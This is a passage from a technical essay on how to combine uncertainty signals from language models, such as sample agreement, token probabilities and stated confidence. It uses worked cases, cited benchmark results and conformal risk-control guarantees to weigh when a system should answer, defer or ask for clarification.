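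The first factor, u(y), comes from the token probabilities. It can be the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability, that value divided by the number of tokens, or the average entropy of the model's choice at each token. The second factor is the average dissimilarity between the delivered answer and the samples. A separate language model scores each pair from 0 to 1.

The formula borrows from minimum Bayes risk decoding, a machine translation method that picks the output with the smallest expected loss when compared with the model's other possible outputs. If any different output counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1 minus the answer's probability. If the loss is dissimilarity instead, the expected loss is the formula's second factor. Vashurin and colleagues propose a loss that multiplies a token-based uncertainty by dissimilarity. They defend this form by testing it against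 alternatives rather than deriving it from a model of when answers are right, and they call the proper balance between the two kinds of evidence an open problem.

Multiplying the two factors would rank cases in the same order as the odds calculation if both factors were calibrated chances of error, both were small, and the two signals were independent given whether the answer is right. Outside those conditions, confidence from one signal can cancel doubt from the other. Suppose the token confidence in Case A were 95%, like the stated confidence, and different answers had a similarity of 0. With u as 1 minus the token confidence, the product is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. A case with 80% token confidence and 80% agreement gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it looks twice as uncertain as Case A. Whenever all the samples match, as in Case B, the product is 0 however low the token confidence is.

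For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues mention a more conservative rule that takes the larger of the two uncertainties. Case A would then score 0.4 and Case B 0.45, both above the third case's 0.2.

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B, using four datasets for question answering, two for translation and one for news summarization. They scored each uncertainty ranking by removing the most uncertain outputs one at a time, up to half of them, and tracking the quality of the rest. A score of 0 means the ranking does no better than chance, and 1 means it matches a perfect ranking. The table averages their results over the three models.

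| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Similarity of samples to the answer | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| CoCoA, the product of the previous two | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| CoCoA Light | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The product beats both of the signals it combines on all three kinds of task, though not with every model. The gain is large for translation but small for question answering, where most decisions about deferral in this literature arise. With Llama, similarity alone scored higher than any version of the product on both trivia (0.614 against at most 0.601) and questions about conversations (0.375 against at most 0.349).

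CoCoA Light, in the last row, needs only one run once deployed, instead of repeated sampling, because a small neural network predicts the second factor from the model's internal activations. Training that network requires sampled answers but no labels. CoCoA Light kept most of the gain, which suggests that the activations contain much of the information that repeated sampling reveals.

A second set of results shows how a fixed formula can make an extra signal harmful. When the system drew several samples and delivered the most probable one, similarity alone averaged 0.58 on question answering. Multiplying it by the uncertainty from the whole answer's probability lowered the score to 0.51, while using the per-token version instead raised it to 0.61. Much of the drop came from school maths, where the whole-answer version cut Mistral's score from 0.85 to 0.56, probably because the probability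 of a worked solution depends heavily on its length. The theorem that extra signals can't hurt applies to η, which would give a useless signal no influence, but a product has no weight that could be reduced to do the same.

The evidence for multiplying the two uncertainties rather than adding them is weaker than it first appears. With the whole answer's probability, adding scored 0.415 averaged over all models and datasets, against 0.471 for multiplying. With the per-token version, the two practically tied, at 0.461 and 0.462. Vashurin and colleagues argue that a sum does worse because it underplays the interaction between the two factors, but a difference in scale seems a better explanation. The negative logarithm of a long answer's probability can be 10 or more, while the dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so the samples barely affect an unweighted sum. Dividing the logarithm by the number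 of tokens puts the two terms on similar scales, and the sum's disadvantage disappears. A sum with tuned weights might do as well as the product or better.

CoCoA's output isn't a probability either. To apply Chow's rule, an engineer still has to map that output to observed accuracy on labelled cases. Since the labels are needed anyway, the engineer might as well use them to set each signal's weight.

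### Fitting the combination to labelled cases

Logistic regression does this directly. It models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum:

ln(odds) = w₀ + w₁ · signal 1 + w₂ · signal 2 + …

and chooses the weights that make the labelled results most probable. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the calculation for Case A has this form: 1.39 + 0.69 − 1.39 = 0.69, which is odds of 2 to 1.

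Logistic regression fits all the weights together. If entropy only repeats the information in agreement, the two together contribute one penalty of −1.39 instead of two. Many ways of dividing that penalty fit the data equally well, so the individual weights mean little, but the probability stays at about 67%. If entropy does add information, the fitted weights can reflect that. McCabe and colleagues found that the number of different meanings a model could produce was a useful warning of error, and entropy reflects that number better than the top share does.

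This approach also needs far fewer labels than a table of all combinations. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per fitted weight. With 200 wrong answers among 1,000, that allows about 20 weights, and four signals need only five. A penalty on large weights also helps by keeping the weight of a useless signal close to zero.

Basic logistic regression assumes that each signal's effect on the log-odds doesn't depend on the other signals. A 6–3–1 split among the samples, for example, has the same effect whether the stated confidence is 95% or 55%. More flexible models, such as sets of decision trees or small neural networks, can learn that low stated confidence matters mainly when the samples are unanimous. But they need more labels to learn such patterns reliably, and their probabilities often need to be rescaled on separate cases because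 they are poorly calibrated.

The kind of question is another input worth including, because correct samples can disagree when a question has several right answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. If 12 of 20 samples name ibuprofen and six name acetaminophen, 18 are right, but the agreement on acetaminophen is only 0.3. If a question has one right answer, such as the active ingredient in Tylenol, 18 right samples produce an agreement of 0.9. When Wang and colleagues mixed questions with different numbers of right answers, most confidence methods became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

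In Case A, this could reverse the decision. Suppose the 6–3–1 split is four times as common among wrong answers as among right ones when a question has one right answer, but equally common among both when it has several. For questions with several right answers, the split then carries no information, so the odds are 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%, and the system should answer even though the four signals are the same. A model that combines only those signals would give a probability between 67% and 89%, depending on how common each kind of question was in the labelled data.

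A system may not know how many right answers a question has. Wang and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require knowing this. It adds up the token-based probabilities of the sampled responses instead of relying on the most common one, so several good answers can all raise the total, while unlikely responses add little. They report better calibration than existing methods on mixed questions, with little loss on questions that have one right answer. The approach works only if wrong answers tend to have low probabilities, because a model that assigns high probability to several wrong answers would also get a high score.

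Weights fitted for one model may not suit another. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, average agreement fell by 15 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B but by only about 6 for the 8B model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model knows more of the acceptable answers and so alternates among more of them. An engineer who replaced the small model with the large one but kept the old weights would penalise split samples too heavily. The engineer would need to refit the weights on the new model's answers, as after a change in the questions.

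## The case for treating disagreement as a reason to defer

To combine signals into one probability, an engineer needs labelled cases that show how the signals behave together, but conflicts may be too rare to provide many such cases. A more cautious approach treats the conflict itself as a warning. In the simple version, the system defers whenever any signal raises doubt. A more ambitious version uses the pattern of disagreement to infer its cause, which may require a response other than deferral.

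### Deferring when any signal raises doubt

Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong, and two signals with fixed thresholds act as alarms. Each alarm catches 70% of the wrong answers but also flags 15% of the right ones. Suppose too that the alarms are independent once we know whether the answer is right. For 1,000 questions, the results are:

| Rule | Wrong answers deferred (of 100) | Right answers deferred (of 900) | Share deferred | Errors among the answers given |
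|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm alone | 70 | 135 | 20.5% | 3.8% |
| Defer on either alarm | 91 | 250 | 34% | 1.4% |
| Defer only on both | 49 | 20 | 7% | 5.5% |

The either-alarm rule's main attraction is that it lets an error through only if both alarms miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time if their misses are independent. Even if they are correlated, the rule catches at least as many errors as the better alarm does alone, and the engineer doesn't need to know how the alarms interact.

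The either-alarm and both-alarm rules treat a case differently only when exactly one alarm goes off. That happens in 27% of cases here, and the answers in those cases are right 85% of the time. By Chow's rule, the system should defer them only if the loss from deferring is less than about 0.15. When that loss is 0.2, as in Cases A and B, the expected loss per question is 0.077 for the either-alarm rule and 0.065 for the both-alarm rule, so the system should answer when the alarms disagree. When the loss from deferring is 0.05, the expected losses are 0.026 and 0.054, so the system should defer. If the model were wrong on 20% of questions, answers with one alarm would be right only 71% of the time, and deferring them would be worthwhile even at a loss of 0.2.

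Correlation between the alarms reduces the benefit. The next table varies the correlation, assuming it is the same for right and wrong answers. The last column shows what a single alarm would achieve if the engineer made it sensitive enough to defer the same share of cases, assuming its scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.

| Correlation | Deferred on either alarm | Errors among answers | Errors with one alarm deferring as many |
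|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.1% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 27.3% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 23.2% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

A fair comparison between rules holds the answer rate fixed. With independent alarms, adding the second seems to cut errors from 3.8% to 1.4%, but more than half of that improvement comes from deferring more cases. When the alarms have a correlation of 0.8, the second adds almost nothing. Under the same assumptions, a calibrated combination of two independent scores would do better than the either-alarm rule, leaving about 0.8% errors at the same answer rate, because it can weigh a strongly favorable score against a slightly unfavorable one.

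The result is worse if the alarms miss the same errors but raise false alarms independently. If the misses overlap completely, the either-alarm rule defers 32% of cases, and 4.4% of the remaining answers are wrong. That error rate is higher than with one alarm, because adding the second removes only right answers.

More alarms can mean more needless deferrals. Four independent alarms that each flag 15% of right answers would together flag 48% of them. The engineer can limit these deferrals by making each alarm less sensitive. Under the same bell curves, two independent alarms that each flag only 7.8% of right answers would together flag 15%, as one alarm did before, but catch 80% of errors instead of 70%. This works only if the alarms carry separate information. Agreement, semantic entropy and set size often come from the same samples, so they shouldn't count as three alarms.

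Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested something close to a both-alarm rule. The task was to mark blood vessels in retinal photographs, accepting or deferring each pixel. Maganti multiplied an uncertainty score by a measure of how close the predicted probability was to 50%, so a pixel scored high only if it was both uncertain and borderline.

Maganti estimated uncertainty from 30 runs with random parts of the network switched off. A threshold on that uncertainty alone deferred 33.4% of pixels and cut the error rate among the rest by 26.5%, while the product deferred only 10.9% and cut it by 48.8%. Maganti also tried a better source of uncertainty, which compared predictions for six rotated or mirrored versions of each image. With that source, both rules cut the error rate by 55.1%, and the product deferred only slightly fewer pixels (12.1% against 13.2%). The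 second signal seems to have helped mainly by making up for a weak first one. The main test used just 20 images, and none of the three policies used closeness to 50% alone, so it isn't clear how much the combination contributed.

### When scattered samples don't mean error

A model's sampled answers can differ because the model doesn't know the answer, because the question has several right answers, or because the question is ambiguous. If the model doesn't know, the system should defer. If there are several right answers, it can give any of them or list them all. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask what the user meant.

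The main evidence that low agreement need not mean error comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared 15 confidence methods on 12,000 factual questions. The questions were divided equally among those with one, two, four and six right answers. Questions in the same subject area used the same templates, which kept difficulty roughly comparable. For example, a question might ask for one person who won a given award between two dates, and a wider range of dates would include more winners. Ten experts checked the underlying facts, because a right answer missing from the list of accepted answers would have counted as a model error.

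For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap between average stated confidence and average agreement widened from 44 to 56 percentage points as the number of right answers per question rose from one to six. Accuracy also rose, so a rule that deferred the questions with the widest gaps would tend to defer the kind of question the model answers better.

Low agreement is still a useful warning. Its AUROC was 0.80 on questions with one right answer and 0.75 on the full mixture. Stated confidence was much weaker, at 0.58 and 0.56. The model's stated confidence was high on average regardless of how many right answers a question had, so the pattern in Case A is normal for this model.

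As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose adding up the token-based probabilities of all the sampled responses. On the mixture, this raised AUROC from 0.753 for plain agreement to 0.767. The gain is small, and the method requires token probabilities. Without them, the sum is uninformative because the shares of all the sampled answers always add up to 1. Counting only the answers that appeared in more than a quarter of the samples gave an AUROC of 0.73, worse than plain agreement.

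*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) extends the comparison to ambiguous questions. It uses 539 sets of three matched questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. On average across five models, all 16 methods did best when every question had a single right answer. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one, semantic entropy scored 0.59 on those questions, 0.43 on questions with several right answers, and 0.44 when single-answer questions were mixed with ambiguous ones. Stated confidence scored 0.61, 0.26 and 0.42, in the same order.

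The scores fell because the signals overstated uncertainty on questions with several right answers and understated it on ambiguous ones. The models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. They settled on one reading and often repeated it across samples, so an ambiguous question can produce unanimous samples, as in Case B. Stated confidence sometimes gave a better warning. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B, it was the best of the 16 methods on the mixture that included ambiguous questions.

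### Whether the pattern reveals the cause

Even with unlimited sampling, the shares of a model's answers cannot show whether the model is mistaken. Suppose a model gives three answers with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, as in Case A. If all three are right and the shares match how often each is the true answer, the model has nothing left to learn. But the shares would look the same if only the third answer were right and the model were badly mistaken.

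Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this problem arises for every distribution of answers. They measure a model's ignorance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution p* and the model's distribution p:

ignorance = Σ p*(y) · ln[p*(y) / p(y)]

This is zero when p* equals p. But if the only right answer is the one to which p gives the lowest probability, that probability is at most 1/K, where K is the number of possible answers, so the ignorance is at least ln K. In the example, it is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. No score computed from the shares alone, including agreement, entropy and the size of a set built from them, can distinguish the two situations.

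Tomov and colleagues also tested this on questions with several right answers, estimating the true distribution of answers from how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. On ordinary trivia, semantic entropy was higher for the question the model knew less about in 73% to 91% of pairs, depending on the model. On questions with several right answers, that fell to between 52% and 67%, where guessing would give 50%.

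That test is stricter than a deferral rule needs. If several drugs are acceptable for type 2 diabetes and a model always names metformin, the test counts it as partly ignorant even though its answer is right. In Wang and colleagues' results, which measured only whether the answer was right, agreement lost much less of its value. The proof also doesn't rule out using other evidence, such as the wording of the question, the content of the samples or the model's internal activations.

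*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) measures how well different signals detect ambiguous questions. On questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear, the number of distinct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and the entropy of the answer distribution each had an AUROC of 0.54. The model's internal activations and a predictor trained on the labels each reached about 0.72.

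They then trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and weighted the two by the predicted chance that the question was ambiguous. For Qwen3 14B, this raised semantic entropy's score from 0.42 to 0.51 on the same scale from random to perfect ranking. When the predictors used all six uncertainty signals in the study, the score rose only from 0.56 to 0.57.

Surprisingly, the true labels improved semantic entropy less than the predicted ones did (0.47 versus 0.51). Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But the ambiguity predictor may also be responding to a question's general difficulty, so the gain isn't clear evidence that recognising ambiguity helped.

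Another approach is to have the model read its own samples. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) showed models ten of their own answers to a question. They instructed the models to abstain if the facts conflicted, to ask for clarification if the answers addressed different readings, and otherwise to answer. Another model played the user. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 40% to between 59% and 64%, depending on the prompt. With a prompt that offered the same choices but no samples, it reached 43%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the samples added at most about two points.

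These accuracies exclude the questions on which the model abstained, and Qwen3 gained mostly by abstaining. The results therefore don't show that reading the samples beats a simple agreement threshold at the same answer rate. Baan and colleagues also report that the models still had difficulty telling when to ask and when to abstain.

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) check each possible reading of a question directly. Their example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films. The model first lists plausible answers. For each one, it writes a clarified question that should lead to that answer, then answers the clarified question several times. The system keeps an answer if the model reliably returns to it. It abstains if no answers remain, answers if one remains, and asks for clarification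 if several do.

This method chose among the three actions better overall than the alternatives Tang and colleagues tried. In most settings, Baan and colleagues' method did little better than always taking the same action, and most earlier ambiguity detectors were close to guessing. But Tang and colleagues determined the correct action for each question by testing whether the model could answer reference versions of the question's different readings. This test resembles their own method and may favour it. The check also doesn't rule out false answers that the model gives consistently. Their definition also requires a model that knows only the 2016 film to answer, although a user who meant the 1967 film would get the wrong name.

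So the objection that few have validated these readings is largely fair. The best reply is that a diagnosis doesn't have to be very reliable if acting on it costs little. Suppose deferring costs 0.2, asking for clarification costs 0.05, and the model is wrong 10% of the time once the user has clarified an ambiguous question. If the question turns out not to be ambiguous, the system defers as it would have done anyway. With p as the probability of ambiguity, the expected loss from asking is

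0.05 + 0.1p + 0.2(1 − p)

which is below 0.2 only when p is greater than one half. The samples' shares alone will rarely justify that much confidence unless ambiguous questions are common to begin with.

Asking for clarification also helps only if the model can then answer correctly. When Baan and colleagues replaced ambiguous questions with clear versions, Gemini's accuracy rose from 59% to 69%, but Qwen3 14B's rose only from 40% to 43%. A model like Qwen3 14B would often still have to defer after asking.

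### Which answers the doubt concerns

The pattern can also show what is at stake. Doubt between two harmless answers matters less than doubt between a harmless answer and a dangerous one, even if agreement and entropy are the same. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, compared ten deferral policies on this basis, using retinal photographs from people screened for diabetic eye disease. The network assigned one of four grades, the two most serious of which required treatment.

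They ran the network 30 times on each photograph, drawing new weights each time, and measured how much the probability of each grade varied:

score for grade k = variance of p(k) / (2 × mean of p(k))

The sum of these scores over all the grades approximates mutual information, a standard measure of how much the runs disagree. Dividing by the mean corrects for the limited room an unlikely grade's probability has to vary. The most serious grade had an average probability of about 6%, so its variance couldn't exceed 0.056, compared with 0.25 for a grade averaging 50%.

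The policies differed in how many serious cases they missed. When the system answered 80% of cases and deferred by the larger of the two serious grades' scores, it graded as safe 30.2% of the serious cases it answered. The figure was 33.9% for mutual information, 40.1% for entropy and 43.9% for a threshold on the top probability. Looking at the serious grades was not enough, since summing their raw variances gave 40.9%. Because all the policies were compared at the same answer rate, these results are more convincing than accuracies that exclude different numbers of cases.

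However, the ranking of the policies depended on how Toure and Stephens produced the repeated runs. When they switched off random parts of the network instead of drawing new weights, the policy that had been best did about as well as mutual information. A policy that defers when probability shifts between a safe grade and a serious one from run to run did much better, and it also came first with five separately trained networks. An engineer would therefore have to repeat the comparison on their own system.

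None of the ten policies ranked cases by the average probability of a serious grade. If those probabilities were accurate, that average would be the natural score for a case the network grades as safe, because it would be the expected rate of missed disease. The experiment shows that it matters which classes the network is unsure about, but it doesn't show that measuring disagreement is the best way to account for this.

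### How Cases A and B come out

If we count the three signals from the samples as one alarm and stated confidence as another, each case sets off exactly one alarm. The 6–3–1 split sets it off in Case A, and the stated confidence of 55% does in Case B. The AI would therefore defer in both cases under the either-alarm rule and answer in both under the both-alarm rule. At a deferral cost of 0.2, answering would be better with the alarms described at the start of this section. In the earlier odds calculations, where the model was wrong on 20% of questions, the answers were 67% and 73% likely to be right, so deferring in both cases would be better with those figures.

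With a diagnosis, the system handles the cases differently. In Case A, its decision depends on what the three answers are. If they are three dates for the same event, they can't all be right, and the system should defer. If they are three common headache drugs, it can give one or list them. If they describe different films with the same title, it should ask which one the user meant. The system should also consider the stakes and still defer if one of the three answers is a dangerous dose.

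The samples provide less information in Case B because they all give the same answer. The model may be right but underconfident, it may be repeating an error, or it may have settled on one reading of an ambiguous question. The system can check whether the question has another reading and, if it does, ask the user which one they meant. If the question is clear, the system can't tell from the pattern whether the answer is right or a repeated error, so the decision again depends on how often similar answers were right in labelled data.

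## The case for guaranteeing the error rate of the final rule

When neither the pattern of disagreement nor the labelled cases can settle a conflict like Case B, an engineer can instead control the system's overall error rate. Using any score, whether one signal or a combination, the engineer sets a threshold that keeps selective risk (the share of the system's answers that are wrong) provably below a target. If the score is poor, the system has to defer more cases but still meets the target.

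### Setting the threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a procedure that works with any trained classifier and any score. With a target of 5% and a permitted failure chance of 5%, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on fresh labelled cases, and record each answer's score and whether the answer is right.
2. Pick a candidate threshold. Count the cases the system would answer (n) and the errors among them (k).
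3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true selective risk at that threshold.
4. Repeat for other thresholds, and use the most permissive one whose bound is below 5%. If none passes, defer every case.

The bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors among n answers would have only a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. With no errors, this reduces to (1 − b)^n = 0.05. For n = 59, b is just under 5%, so 59 answered cases without an error certify a risk below 5% at 95% confidence. Each observed error raises the requirement:

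| Errors observed | Answered cases needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 336 | 3.0% |

Only answered cases count towards these totals, so a very strict threshold can leave too little data to guarantee its error rate. In tests on medical images, Mehrtens and colleagues found that the accuracy they could guarantee eventually fell as the system rejected more images, because too few remained for a tight bound.

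The 95% refers to the draw of labelled cases. If many engineers each collected their own labelled set and followed the procedure, at most 5% of them would get a threshold whose long-run risk exceeds the target. The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular answer, and a batch of 100 future answers can still contain more than five errors by chance.

With enough labels, the bound can be very tight. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 labelled images and allowed a 0.1% chance that the bound would fail. With a target error rate of 5% on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, their ResNet-50 classifier answered 49% of the test images and got 4.7% of those wrong. The choice of score still mattered. When another of their networks answered 60% of the images, ranking by its top probability gave a 10% error rate, while ranking by how much its output varied over repeated runs gave more than 20%.

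The guarantee therefore doesn't determine which signal to use. With a rule based on stated confidence, the AI might answer Case A and defer Case B, while with one based on agreement it might do the opposite, and both rules could meet the same 5% target. The engineer could then pick the rule that lets the AI answer more cases.

Some conformal methods aim for a weaker guarantee that needs fewer labels. One, called linear expectation constraints, approves a threshold if the number of errors plus one is at most 5% of the answered cases, so 20 answers without an error are enough. The intended guarantee is an average over all the labelled sets the engineer might have drawn, so the error rate at the threshold in use could be well above the target. But *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives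 an exact counterexample in which even the average exceeds the target. The measured error rate can fall as well as rise when the threshold is relaxed, so the most permissive threshold that passes may have passed by luck.

The repair starts from a threshold that separate labelled data show to be safe with some margin. It then relaxes the threshold, adding few enough cases that the margin can absorb any extra errors. On three question-answering benchmarks, the system answered more questions than it did with the starting threshold, but only slightly more when the margin was small.

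### Correcting for the number of thresholds

The same kind of luck affects the stronger guarantee when the engineer tries many thresholds. The simple correction described earlier divides the permitted chance of failure among the thresholds, so trying 100 of them raises the number of error-free answers needed from 59 to 149. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which tries only 13 thresholds for 5,000 labelled cases and so needs 109 error-free answers.

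*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a separate hypothesis test and describes a way to avoid dividing the 5% error allowance among them. The engineer starts with the strictest threshold at which the AI answers enough cases for the test to be passable, relaxes it step by step, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can therefore be approved only if the first unsafe one tested passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The engineer has to fix the order before looking at the labels.

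Dong and Shinnou (2026) apply this approach to language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They prove the guarantee for a version that divides the allowed chance of failure among a fixed set of thresholds. They say their experiments used sequential testing without this division, but their printed algorithm tries every threshold and keeps the most permissive one that passes, instead of stopping at the first threshold that fails. Neither the proof for the divided version nor the one for sequential testing covers that algorithm.

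The experiments covered seven models and used semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. Each test was repeated on 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves. The table gives average results for five models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Answer rate, 10% target | Errors among answers, 10% target | Answer rate, 5% target |
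|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 86.5% | 9.2% | 66.1% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 18.2% | 83.9% | 9.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 76.6% | 9.2% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 60.8% | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 13.2% | 7.1% | 4.1% |

For Vicuna 13B, the 5% target was attainable in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. For the smaller Vicuna 7B, which got 41% of the questions wrong, no threshold passed for the 10% target in 66 splits, and none passed for the 5% target in any split.

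These averages are good, but they don't directly test the guarantee, which limits how often a threshold misses the target. If the results for Qwen2.5 7B followed a bell curve with the reported mean of 9.2% and standard deviation of 0.7 points, about one split in eight would have exceeded 10%. Chance variation in the test half causes some of that spread, so this doesn't prove that the guarantee failed.

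In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) scanned 100 thresholds on science questions without correcting for the number of thresholds tested. They set a 10% risk target and allowed a 5% chance of exceeding it, but the measured risk exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of 500 trials, depending on the model. They attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but the exact bound is valid for any sample size. The uncorrected scan and chance variation in the test half of the data are more likely explanations.

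The choice of bound also affects whether a threshold can be found. Dong and Shinnou compared the exact bound, which needs 59 error-free answers for a 5% target, with a simpler one from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs 600. On trivia questions, they found no threshold for that target in any split for six of the seven models using Hoeffding's bound, but the exact bound gave them one in every split for three of those six.

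The guarantee also depends on how answers are graded. For trivia, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was high enough. By that standard, Qwen2.5 3B got 84% of the questions right, while the three-billion-parameter Llama tested by Hobelsberger and colleagues got 50% of its trivia questions right. Dong and Shinnou's grading may have been too lenient, so the actual error rate could be well above the certified one.

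Random labelling mistakes tend to have the opposite effect, because most accepted answers are right, so a random mistake usually marks a right answer as wrong. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels, Qwen3 4B's answer rate fell from 85% to 57% and its error rate from 7.0% to 2.8%.

### Guarantees for several signals

The easiest way to use several signals is to learn how to combine them into one score on one set of labelled cases, then set the score's threshold on another. The final rule then has only one threshold, however many signals the score combines.

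If the engineer wants a separate threshold for each signal, the correction has to cover every combination of thresholds. *Learn then Test* makes the correction less strict by testing promising combinations first. When one passes, its share of the permitted failure chance goes to neighbouring combinations, which makes them easier to approve. In one experiment, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used this method to set two thresholds for an image classifier, one for rejecting unfamiliar images and one for building prediction sets. They allowed a 10% failure chance, and the classifier missed its targets in 10% of trials.

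The correction covers all the approved combinations at once, so the engineer can choose the one with the highest answer rate on the same labelled data. But the guarantee applies only to the complete rule. Suppose a certified system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the engineer then adds another check. If the check defers 10% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, 45 errors remain among 710 answers, and the error rate rises from 5% to 6.3%. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) derives the general result that an extra check raises the error rate whenever it defers a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

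Combining signals doesn't necessarily let the system answer more questions. In Salem and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 4B answered 77% of the questions with a trained combination of scores and 85% with a single score based on the probability of the chosen option, at similar error rates. This is only one model on one benchmark, but it is a reason to check whether a more complicated score improves on a simpler one.

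There is also a limit that no procedure can avoid. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a lower bound on the share of cases a system must defer:

share deferred ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

where μ is the error rate when the system answers everything, α is the target, and M is the highest risk of any case. For Llama 3.1 8B in the table above, μ is 0.271. With a 10% target and signals that identify some answers as certainly wrong (M = 1), the system must defer at least 19% of questions. If the signals never indicate an error chance above 50%, the minimum is 43%. The actual system deferred about 39%. Better signals can therefore reduce deferrals a good deal, even though the guarantee is valid without them.

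### How contested cases can fail under a valid guarantee

The main weakness of this approach is that selective risk is an average over all answered cases. Suppose a system answers 1,000 cases. The signals agree on 900 of them, and 2% of those answers are wrong. The other 100 are contested, and 32% of those answers are wrong. That makes 18 + 32 = 50 errors, so the overall risk is 5% and a 5% guarantee holds, even though nearly a third of the contested answers are wrong. If a deferral is one-fifth as bad as an error, deferring all the contested cases would be as bad as 20 errors, while answering them produces 32.

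The procedure makes this outcome more likely because it selects the most permissive threshold that passes. When the system makes fewer errors on easy cases, it can give riskier answers elsewhere and still pass. If the error rate on the agreed cases fell from 2% to 1%, the system could meet the same 5% target with 41% of its contested answers wrong.

Chow's rule avoids this problem because it applies to each case separately. An engineer can use both methods, first setting the threshold by Chow's rule on a rescaled score and then testing whether the result meets the overall target. Since there is only one candidate, the test needs no correction for multiple testing. This works only if the score reflects the higher risk of contested cases. A score based on agreement alone, for instance, would give Case B the same value as any other unanimous case.

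### A separate guarantee for contested cases

The obvious remedy is to set a second target for contested cases. At a deferral cost of 0.2, a suitable target is an error rate of at most 20%. With 100 labelled contested cases, the system meets this target at 95% confidence if it makes 13 errors or fewer. If its true error rate on these cases were 10%, it would pass about 88% of the time. If the rate were 32%, it would almost certainly fail, and would have to defer contested cases or use a stricter threshold for them.

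Requiring a single rule to meet both targets doesn't increase the chance of wrongly approving it. A rule that misses a target has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that target, and it must pass both tests to be approved. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove this for any number of targets.

The main drawback of this guarantee is the number of labels it needs. If a tenth of all cases are contested, a random sample needs about 1,000 labelled cases to include 100 contested ones. If 2% are contested, it needs about 5,000. The engineer can reduce this number because the system can detect conflicting signals without labels. It can compute the signals on many unlabelled cases, and people can then label a random sample of the contested ones. The model still has to run on all of those unlabelled cases.

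Salem and colleagues measured the downside of group guarantees, although they grouped questions by difficulty rather than by whether they were contested or agreed. They set a threshold for each of the easy, medium and hard groups, and for broader groups that the system could fall back on when a question didn't pass its own group's threshold. They calibrated each broader group's threshold only on questions that the narrower groups had left unanswered. Because they chose the thresholds separately, they divided the permitted chance of failure among all the groups.

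With a 10% error target, the answer rate fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3 4B, from 70% to 48% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 29% to 8% for Gemma 3 4B. Qwen and Llama never exceeded the target in 500 trials. But Qwen's error rate was far below it, at 1.8%, so the system deferred many questions it could have answered within the target. Dividing the chance of failure among five groups accounted for about 11 of the 37 percentage points that Qwen lost. On a harder benchmark with 57 subjects, the system answered almost no questions.

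Very small groups can't pass. Salem and colleagues set a minimum of 30 labelled cases per group, but with a 10% target and five groups, even an error-free group needs 44 answered cases to pass. The engineer should therefore define only a few groups, based on the conflicts that matter most. But a single guarantee for all contested cases could still hide errors in a dangerous kind of conflict, just as the overall guarantee can hide errors in the contested cases.

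### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

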